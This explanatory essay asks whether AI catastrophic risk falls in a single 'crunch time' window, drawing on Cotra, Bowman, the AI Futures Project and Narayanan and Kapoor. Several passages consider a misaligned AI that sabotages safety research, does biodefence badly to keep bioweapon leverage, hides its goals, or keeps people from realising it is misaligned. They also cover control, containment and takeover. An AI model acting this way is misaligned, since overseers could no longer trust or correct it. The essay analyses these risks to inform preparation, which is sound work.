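# Is AI Catastrophic Risk Concentrated in a Single Window? The Objections and What They Mean for Preparation

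## What does it mean to say that AI risk falls in a single window?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable with each generation, and some researchers believe later generations could cause harm on the scale of a world war or worse, including human extinction. Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent such harm, expect the period of danger to be short. They think the risk will rise steeply around the time when AI can do most of what skilled people do, stay high for months or years, and then fall, because by then the systems will be either safe or beyond anyone's control.

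Crunch time is the usual name for a short period in which people make an unusually large share of the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out. The single-window view is that most AI catastrophic risk, and most of the chance to reduce it, falls in one such period around human-level AI. Funders can reasonably save their money for that period if they accept this view, but otherwise they have to worry about harm that comes well before or long after it.

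### Basic terms

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for nearly the same thing, and in February 2026 it still classed AGI as hypothetical. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system might do this without matching people at everything, if it automated enough of science or the economy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many who hold the single-window view expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI doing AI research.

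Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This definition does not specify whose intentions count, so a system aligned with a small group may be dangerous to everyone else. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. It does not require a failure of alignment, since the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

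In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. "Catastrophe" alone also covers disasters from which civilisation could recover, such as a pandemic that kills many millions of people.

### Decisions spread over time

The most careful treatment of crunch time as a concept is a short post by Rose Hadshar (2023), *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* It starts from all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. These decisions differ in importance, meaning how much they change the outcome, and in how easy they are to influence. Nobody can influence a past decision. How easy it is to influence the rest depends on who is trying. For example, a person two introductions away from the US president has options that most people lack.

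Hadshar gave no examples, but a reader supplied some in the comments. They include OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an engineer's choice of reward function for training a model, a legislature's choice of rules, and a laboratory's decision to publish a method or keep it secret. These are very different kinds of decision, and some, such as the public's taste for chatbots, are not made by anyone in particular.

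Hadshar says that nobody knows how the decisions are distributed over time. They may form one dense cluster, which is what people usually mean by "crunch time". They may form several clusters with quieter years between them. The decisions people can still influence may gradually become less important as humanity loses its power to affect events. Or the most important decisions may already have been made. Hadshar also allows for an abrupt end, in which an AI takeover suddenly leaves people with no more decisions to make.

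Even the single cluster can vary widely. Crunch time could last one day or five years, and it could involve one decision by one actor or many thousands of decisions by many thousands of actors. The clusters may also come at different times for different people. For example, the decisive period for government officials may not coincide with the one for engineers in an AI laboratory.

Hadshar still thinks the concept is useful where a cluster is likely enough. It can signal when to stop building up skills and position and start using them for direct results, and it can help many people to act at once. Both uses depend on people recognising the period when it comes. The signal works if an observer's probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65%, but not if that probability stays around 48% for years, however dense the cluster really is. Hadshar reported in 2023 that she had seen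 no work on which concrete signs would mark the start. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grant-maker, has since offered a candidate, the automation of AI research. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she discussed a window of perhaps 12 months that opens once this has happened.

Hadshar's analysis treats the single-window view as one of several hypotheses about how decisions are distributed over time. It offers no evidence for one hypothesis over another, and Hadshar does not claim that it does. Much of the argument about AI risk, however, concerns when people get hurt rather than when decisions are made.

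### Harm, settlement and influence

To say that risk is concentrated can mean three things: that the harm occurs within a short period; that the outcome is settled within a short period, whenever the harm occurs; or that action has most of its effect within a short period. People who talk about crunch time tend to treat these as one claim, but any of them can be true without the others.

An outcome may be settled long before anyone suffers from it. Suppose a government hands control of its power grid and army to a misaligned AI system. The outcome is settled when people can no longer switch the system off, though the deaths, if there are any, may follow years later. Some definitions in the field already date the catastrophe this way, without requiring that anyone has yet been harmed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats the danger as an "absorbing"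 loss of human control, meaning one with no way out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

Conversely, harm can be concentrated in a short period without resolving the risk. A terrorist group with an AI assistant might start a pandemic that kills millions within a year, after which the survivors rebuild. The same attack would still be possible the year after.

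The best time to reduce a risk can come well before the danger itself, because protective measures have a lead time, the interval between the decision to start a measure and the day it works. Cotra gives the example of a stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment, which takes so long to build that waiting for AI to help may be a mistake. If an engineered pathogen appears in the middle of crunch time, the most important decision may have been whether to order those supplies several years earlier.

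It is also unclear whether a given person has the most influence near the end. The post *Slowing AI* examines the common claim that time is worth more shortly before developers deploy the critical models. By then, researchers will have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems look like, and companies can put extra resources into making the actual system safe. But the field will also be more crowded, which would tend to shrink each actor's share of the influence. The post concludes that, roughly speaking, time is more valuable in this period, but how much more depends on the goal and is unclear even for particular goals.

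There may also be no moment when the outcome is settled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. If so, the loss need not happen on any particular day, and it becomes hard to say when a window would open or close.

The strongest form of the single-window view requires that the outcomes of AI risk be settled, and the chances to influence them be concentrated, in the same short period. When the harm occurs matters less. A forecast that AI disasters will be sudden therefore supports the view less than it first appears to, and a forecast that the harm will unfold over decades does not by itself refute it.

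### Hazard and survival

A little mathematics makes the idea of concentration exact. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In each short interval dt, the probability of having survived, S, shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt, so that dS/dt = −h(t)S. Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = exp(−∫h(u)du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

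The total risk up to time t is 1 − S(t). The area under the hazard curve is the cumulative hazard, which is close to the total risk when both are small and exceeds it when they are large. The curve h(t) describes the risk profile, which is how the chance of catastrophe is spread over time.

As an illustration, not a forecast, a total risk of 20% over 50 years implies a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. Spread evenly, the hazard is about 0.45% a year. If 90% of the cumulative hazard falls in two years, the hazard is about 10% a year during those two and about 0.05% a year during the other 48. A third case puts 45% in each of two separate two-year peaks. Each case also assumes a safety measure that halves the hazard for only two years, during a peak if there is one.

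| Risk profile | Hazard per year | Total risk over 50 years | Total risk after halving the hazard for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.45% throughout | 20% | 19.6% |
| One two-year peak | 10% in the peak, 0.05% otherwise | 20% | 11.5% |
| Two two-year peaks | 5% in each peak, 0.05% otherwise | 20% | 15.9% |

The same measure, applied for the same length of time, removes 8.5 percentage points of risk if the risk is concentrated in a single window, but less than half a point if the risk is spread evenly. Under the flat profile, the measure would have to stay in force for 45 years to achieve the same benefit. This is why the single-window view appeals to anyone with limited resources. But if the measure covers two low-risk years and misses the peak, total risk falls only from 20% to about 19.96%.

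The example also assumes that halving the hazard is equally feasible in every year and that actions taken during the peak don't affect later hazards. Both assumptions are doubtful. The shape of the curve also depends on which event it tracks. The hazard of losing control and the hazard of mass death can have quite different curves in the same future. For a gradual loss of influence over decades, the formula can't be applied until someone defines the threshold that counts as the event.

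Anyone who thinks the present is dangerous and hopes for a long future must believe that humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan and others have called a time of perils. A constant hazard of 0.45% a year leaves an 80% chance of survival after 50 years but only about 11% after 500, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general result that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite, which roughly requires that the world eventually grows ever safer. The time-of-perils claim is much weaker than the single-window view, because a time of perils might last for centuries and contain many peaks in risk. It is also contested. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

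### What gives a profile its shape

Whether the curve has a spike depends largely on what produces the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk from asteroids or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts, while step risk is concentrated during or just after a particular event. McAleese counts the creation of the first superintelligence as such an event and expects total risk to stop rising soon afterwards, because by then either the catastrophe will have happened or an aligned superintelligence will exist that could prevent all the others.

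This is the single-window view in its purest form, and it depends mostly on the last clause. Even if an aligned superintelligence could remove every further danger, the people it serves might not ask it to, and its successors might be less well aligned. There may also be more than one dangerous step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a future with a sequence of risky technological experiments, each with its own chance of disaster, which would produce a series of spikes in risk.

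Formal models differ on this point, mostly because they make different assumptions. Gan models an 18-month takeoff in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. Each month at a given level of capability adds state risk, and each gain in capability adds step risk. With development at full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, an average hazard of nearly 8% a month, and the danger ends when the takeoff does. The 75% is based on judgements about risk, not measurements. In one case in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by contrast, an economy run by transformative AI grows exponentially and does nothing to mitigate existential risk, so the extinction hazard keeps rising, by a steady amount per year in one version and towards a ceiling in another. In each model, the later course of the hazard follows from an assumption about the world after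 transformative AI, so neither is independent evidence of how the hazard would actually change over time.

The evidence doesn't yet show which shape is right either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. Planning for the wrong shape may also increase the danger as well as waste money. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the transition could go badly, points out that a measure against one bad scenario can make another more likely, particularly when the choice is between controlling AI tightly and distributing it widely.

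The main rivals to a single window around human-level AI are these:

- People misuse systems well short of human level to cause a catastrophe, so that much of the risk comes before the supposed window.
- Humanity undergoes gradual disempowerment, a slow and possibly irreversible loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation.
- Many smaller AI harms add up and weaken society until it can collapse, a pattern known as accumulative risk.
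- The alignment problem returns with each new generation of AI, so that the hazard has a series of peaks.
- The transition is technically safe, and a small group then uses obedient AI to gain lasting control, or some set of values or some regime becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

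## Why do many safety researchers expect one short, decisive period?

The single-window view rests on an argument about what AI can do before, during and after the automation of AI research. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems well below human level cannot take control from people or do comparable damage, so there is little risk before the window opens.
2. Once AI can carry out AI research without people, progress becomes very fast, and systems go from controllable to uncontrollable within months or a few years.
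3. By the end of that period, AI is either beyond anyone's control or able and disposed to manage later risks, so there is little left for people to prevent.
4. People can still change the outcome during the period, and they have far more help from AI than they had before it.

If all four are true, most of the catastrophic risk, and most of the chance to reduce it, falls between the automation of AI research and the arrival of systems that nobody can control.

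A weaker first premise, that such systems cannot take over, would be easier to defend. But it would show only that the risk of an AI takeover starts late. It would not rule out an earlier catastrophe of another kind, such as an engineered pandemic.

Under the third premise, the period ends either in a catastrophe or with an AI that can prevent all later catastrophes, as in McAleese's account of step risk. The premise is false if the period can end any other way.

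The fourth premise matters because danger alone does not make a period a good time to act. Someone falling from a building is in great danger but can do almost nothing about it. People who expect a decisive period usually think the AI systems creating the danger could also do much of the work to avert it.

### Cotra's twelve months

Ajeya Cotra set out this reasoning in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 20 October 2025 and published in February 2026. When it was recorded, she was an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. She has since moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

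Cotra thinks that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks crunch time begins when AI has taken over all or nearly all the research at the leading AI company. Progress once expected to take 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems might not be very dangerous at first, but the default path could lead to uncontrollable superintelligence in about 12 months. This figure is a rough judgement, and Cotra also mentions windows of two and six years. Whether AI research has begun to speed itself up is a separate, empirical question.

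By default, nearly all the work AI systems do would go into building better AI and more chips. Cotra wants to redirect as much of it as possible to protection. Some systems would work on aligning the next generation, which would then help align the one after. Others would look for flaws in the software of power grids and weapons, so that engineers could repair them before attackers found them. AI could also speed up work on protecting people from dangerous pathogens by helping to detect new diseases, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment. Cotra also hopes that AI could improve collective decision-making, for example by finding policies that many people would accept.

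She admits that it sounds odd to rely on the source of a problem to solve it, but thinks there are good precedents. Cars, for example, helped both criminals and the police. She worries about how little time there would be to strike the same balance with AI.

It is also unclear how far the AIs could be trusted. Wiblin suggested that misaligned AI would mainly spoil the alignment research, since an AI has an obvious motive to sabotage work on its own goals, and that the other uses would be easier. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, because they might then realise it was misaligned.

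The plan therefore depends on getting useful work out of systems that people do not yet trust. Cotra is fairly optimistic that early systems would be manageable with control techniques, which prevent an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. But checking everything the systems produce slows the work down, and people who check too little may give the systems the power to take over.

### What the plan needs

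Cotra's plan requires a period in which AI is very useful for safety research and still controllable. This period must last at least six months to a year without any special effort to slow down. If AI instead went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks of some breakthrough, people would have no time to respond and probably would not notice.

People must also be able to see the period coming. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor guide because systems reach the top scores long before they could threaten the world. Cotra would put more weight on how much a company's research has actually sped up. She also wants to know what fraction of changes to a company's code AI both writes and reviews, since a high fraction would show that people were leaving the process. But a company with a large lead might keep its best systems secret. If that secrecy delayed everyone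 else's warning by six months, half of a 12-month window would be gone.

The order in which AI acquires skills also matters. Cotra describes systems that are brilliant at AI research and bad at everything else, even safety research. In that case, people could know for six months that the intelligence explosion had begun and have no AI that could help them. She thinks a less extreme version is more likely. AI should be good at much of safety research early, because that work resembles ordinary machine-learning research, but she expects it to be weaker at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. One remedy is to use the AI systems that are good at research to train others in the missing skills.

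Some work will be hard to speed up, however capable AI systems are. American and Chinese officials would probably still have to meet in person before they accepted an agreement. Even a hundred AIs working in parallel on a deep theoretical problem must find the first insight before they can look for one that builds on it.

Even if all these conditions hold, Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because the companies never made the switch. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might assign only 0.1% of it, the equivalent of 100 people, to safety because its competitors were close behind. The leading companies say publicly that AI will help make later AI safe, but none has committed to a specific share of AI labour, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. A law requiring a fixed share would be hard to write, because regulators would have to decide what counts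 as safety research and have the expertise to check. Cotra would rather see companies raise the share steadily as their systems improve, so that they don't need a huge jump at the end.

This expected failure complicates the fourth premise. It would happen during the window, but the best chance to prevent it might come earlier, when companies are under less pressure and can still agree to rules. Cotra herself says the idea of a treaty to slow AI development would take years to become familiar enough for governments to use. She also rejects waiting until crunch time to act, though she expects AI labour to be especially valuable then.

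### An earlier version from inside a laboratory

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, described a similar picture in *The Checklist*. It is his own view of what a leading developer would have to do, and he stresses that it does not commit Anthropic to anything. He divides the work into three chapters according to how capable the company's best models are. His "transformative AI" can replace people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research, so it is close to human-level AI.

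The first chapter, preparation, covers the time before such systems exist, and Bowman expects it to involve most of the work. The company must stay close to the frontier because its safety research depends on access to the most capable models. It must align early human-level systems well enough to get useful research out of them, and build safeguards that would hold even if those systems tried to cause serious harm. It must also protect its models from theft, design tests for dangers that have not yet appeared, support defences outside the company and be ready to pause. Bowman does not require a perfect solution to alignment at this stage, since nobody would yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions. He leaves aligning much more capable systems to the next chapter.

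In the second chapter, the company has AI do its "homework". The best models can do the work of human researchers but are not yet dramatically better than people in most fields. With their help, the company must solve alignment for substantially superhuman AI, or at least find a reliable way to rule out catastrophic loss of control. It must also defend its models against the most capable state attackers and test nearly every technical advance for new dangers. It should offer governments and others AI tools for making high-stakes decisions. It leaves the largest questions about governing superhuman AI to the third chapter.

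The third chapter, life after transformative AI, contains no tasks. By then the models are broadly superhuman and act faster than people can follow, so a company that has not already solved the main safety problems is unlikely to recover. Bowman expects the company will already have made its most important decisions. He hopes institutions with democratic legitimacy, some of which may not exist yet, will make the rest.

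Bowman and Cotra both expect the outcome to be largely settled before superhuman systems are in wide use. But Bowman puts most of the work before the window, and his second chapter depends on AI being able to replace human researchers without setting off an intelligence explosion. If progress becomes very fast as soon as AI automates research, this chapter might last only a few months, and people would have to do in advance much of the work that he assigns to AI. Bowman himself thinks the chapter may begin gradually and end abruptly, and that the company should be more prepared for the third chapter than will seem natural at the time.

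Researchers at Anthropic later made a related point on the company's Alignment Science Blog. They thought it unlikely that, before AI took over much of the research, anyone would understand alignment well enough to know whether a given system was aligned. The company might then underuse its best tools because it distrusted them, or trust them and fail to notice sabotage.

### Making the window longer

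The length of the window is partly a choice. If there were a clear warning that 12 months remained, Cotra would want the world to take 10 or 20 years instead. She prefers slow, continuous progress to a complete stop, because capability could jump suddenly when the stop ended. She also treats a pause as a matter of degree, since the share of AI labour used to build better AI can be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. Advancing AI a little further might be worthwhile if it produced systems that were much better at biodefence and still easy to control.

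The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, works out such a slowdown year by year in *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group calls the new scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

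Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capability, raise it together and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. At this level, Alexander argues, secure buildings and constant monitoring could contain even misaligned systems while those systems worked on alignment. The pause comes before superintelligence because the same precautions would not contain it.

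In an interview for the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, explained why a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on correcting errors as they appeared. They might also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence to redo training runs, which would add to the delay. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment by themselves even in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, but developers would first have to produce them.

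The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

A slowdown can also last only so long. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements tend to break down, and that cheaper training would eventually let a country cheat with a few hidden computers. An estimated 1.5% or so of chips would escape the first search, and after somewhat more than a decade they might be enough for a secret intelligence explosion. He concludes that the two governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but that would not make the deal itself more durable.

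A slowdown that failed could also leave the world worse off. Companies would have kept building data centres, so a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore requires the two sides to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement collapses.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised further doubts. One thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres would then achieve little.

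A decade can still count as a window, because it is short compared with the centuries that a time of perils might last and contains most of the risk if the risk before and after it is low. But the practical advice depends on the window's length. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 15% and that a safety measure halves the hazard for one year. If the whole risk falls in one year, the measure reduces it to about 7.8%. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the same measure reduces it only to about 14.3%. A longer window also gives slower measures time to work. A programme that takes three years to set up would be useless if it began at the start of a one-year window, but would cover most of a ten-year one.

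The decisions would probably not be spread evenly either. Under Plan A, the governments must first agree to slow down, then decide when to raise the ceiling, and later whether to trust AI with some government powers. Everything else depends on the first decision, which Kokotajlo and his interviewer imagine a president facing in 2028 or 2029. A successful slowdown might therefore be a single window of risk containing several clusters of important decisions, the earliest well before AI matches the best human experts.

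### Where the rivals disagree

The rival profiles reject different premises of the argument. People who fear catastrophic misuse or accumulative risk deny that AI below human level is too weak to do comparable damage. Gradual disempowerment casts doubt on the same premise, because people could lose their influence without any system being able to seize it. It also conflicts with the claim that AI will go from controllable to uncontrollable in only months or a few years. People who expect AI to change the world slowly deny that claim directly.

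The remaining disputes are about how the period ends. If the alignment problem returns with each generation, an AI that is safe at human level may still be unable to manage the risks from its successors. The third way for the period to end is in power concentration and lock-in, where AI stays under control but the people who control it do not use it to remove the later risks.

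## What if AI changes the world slowly, with no sharp turning point?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known opponents of the idea that AI will go from controllable to uncontrollable within months. They set out their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's large effects to take decades even if the systems improve quickly, and they think no level of ability, including human level, will be a sharp turning point.

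They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it. It is also partly advice, because they argue that people can keep control of AI as a tool and should treat it as one.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that AI forecasters often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and harms come once people deploy it, so a leap in methods would not immediately produce a leap in either.

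People who expect AI to change the world slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the rest of the factory as it was, which gained them little. The savings came when they laid out the whole factory around the production line, which required new buildings, new training and different ways of hiring. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics.

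Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces several such speed limits. One is caution where mistakes can do serious harm. When they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

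Another limit is the need to learn from the real world. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this kind of delay can arise because developers must wait for failures to learn from and because the public may not want to be test subjects. Similarly, clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI proposes the drug.

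Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more direct reason for doubting that human-level AI is a threshold. Once machines can do a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. If AGI means the ability to do all economically valuable work, this shift keeps adding tasks that AI must be able to do to qualify. Narayanan went further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote published in July in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. He distinguished self-improving AI, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four automatically brings the others.

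### Why they prefer resilience

If no single event decides the outcome, it makes little sense to save all resources for one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their proposals include using AI to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, paying experts who report such flaws, screening orders for synthetic biology products, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker has used AI.

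Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, as the main defence. They explain why most fully in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its unforeseen dangers may justify extraordinary government action. They say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months, unless governments also restricted open models and controlled what companies and researchers may publish. Even then, one cheaper way of training a model could undo the effort. They accept some modest measures, such as testing before release, which could give defenders time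 to prepare.

Resilience is also hard to build, as the two authors partly concede. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and the authors think the US federal government is bad at this. They also concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Hospitals and small utilities usually have to go through it, so slow diffusion could leave defenders further behind. The authors' case on misuse therefore depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, not on the speed of diffusion.

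### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published a few months after the original essay, disputes six of the essay's claims. Most of the reply depends on the prediction that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and eventually become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant.

The group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures are weak evidence of how deeply people rely on AI. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for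 a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

But the AI Futures Project's scenario does not require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The important users in it are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and have strong reasons to use their newest models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

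The group also doubts that the real world imposes a fixed limit on learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that current AI learns inefficiently from data. One reader of the reply, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners might be reusing abilities that evolution gave them, which engineers could find hard to reproduce.

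The two sides disagree about control because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and limits on access to be enough, even if AI is not aligned, because they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. The AI Futures Project would use such controls for AI near human level, as in Plan A, but not beyond it. It says that relying on them against a hostile superintelligence would be like relying on ordinary web security against a national intelligence agency.

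Several of these disputes are empirical. Researchers can measure how heavily people use AI and how much data it needs to learn a skill. They can also test whether AI alone forecasts elections better than trained people with AI tools. Narayanan's group is testing whether AI agents can do original research. It gives them a few thousand dollars and a problem that other researchers have solved but not yet published, and those researchers judge the results.

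Better data on AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement, because governments would still have to decide how to act on a danger whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they think probability estimates for AI risk are too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters have also differed tenfold over the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, and that waiting for certainty was a mistake in early 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading. The two sides agree on several policies, including transparency requirements and international cooperation.

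### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The two sides also disagree about how much self-improvement matters. The AI Futures Project treats it as the central question. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it at first, because they thought an AI that improved its own design would still face the same limits outside the laboratory. But in a footnote to their September 2025 newsletter, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless and until there is such a discontinuity.

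He also said that self-improvement is achievable in a laboratory, though the pair had written ten months earlier that the field was nowhere close to it. Some of this difference may come from the definition, since "self-improvement" can mean an automated search for small adjustments to a model or the replacement of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects AI to improve first at what is easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and much later at creativity.

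Most of the direct evidence from 2026 is self-reported by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. But the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and capabilities report published with the model that month, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

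A very large gain in one part of a job can still fall well short of doubling productivity overall. Narayanan puts coding and debugging at perhaps one-third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that third eight times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole job would take 2/3 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 71%, making the engineer about 1.4 times as productive. AI research is not ordinary software engineering, and producing eight times as much code is not the same as coding eight times as fast, so the figure for AI research could be different.

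Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A simple model, not theirs, shows why "not yet" matters. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. The total gain, as a multiple of the initial improvement, is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, it grows without limit. A loop can therefore look modest for years and become powerful after a fairly small increase in r. The lack of a self-sustaining loop today is evidence against an intelligence explosion now, but much weaker evidence against one later.

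Some of the companies are counting on a stronger feedback loop. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. This is evidence of what the companies intend, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

Adoption is slower outside the laboratories. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that 22% of US firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, based on the Census Bureau's broader question. That share includes both firms that use AI occasionally and firms that depend on it, so it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, but Anthropic's figure is rising much faster.

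Narayanan suggests that unreliability is one reason for the slower pace. His group found that accuracy rose sharply across models that three leading companies released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A business can do much less with an AI agent that may fail at any of its tasks 30% of the time than with one that always succeeds at the same 70% of them.

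### Effects on the risk profile

Slow diffusion spreads out the hazards that grow as more people use AI. It may also reduce them, because early failures are smaller and people have time to respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers to halt trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poor safety record, lost its licence. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, social media is a less encouraging precedent. Its harms are hard to attribute to any one product, and regulators were slow to act.

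But the speed limits apply mostly to changes that need many people's cooperation, such as patients enrolling in a trial or managers reorganising a factory. An attacker needs no such cooperation, and neither would a misaligned AI system inside the company that built it. Such a system could do harm while researchers were training it, testing it or using it for their own work, before any customer had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same defences outside the laboratory that protect against misuse, and on people refusing to give the system much power. Whether those defences would hold depends on the system's capabilities, which slow adoption elsewhere does not determine.

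The hazard rate can therefore have two parts, one from use across the economy and one from research inside a few companies. In the earlier illustration, the total risk was 20% over 50 years. Suppose half the cumulative hazard comes from wider use and is spread evenly, while the other half comes from a laboratory within two years. Halving the hazard from both sources during those two years would reduce the total risk to about 15.2%. If only a tenth of the cumulative hazard came from the laboratory, the total would fall to about 18.8%, still roughly three times the reduction achieved if all the risk were spread evenly. But figures on business adoption would be little help in detecting that the two years had begun.

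## Can AI short of human level enable a catastrophe through misuse?

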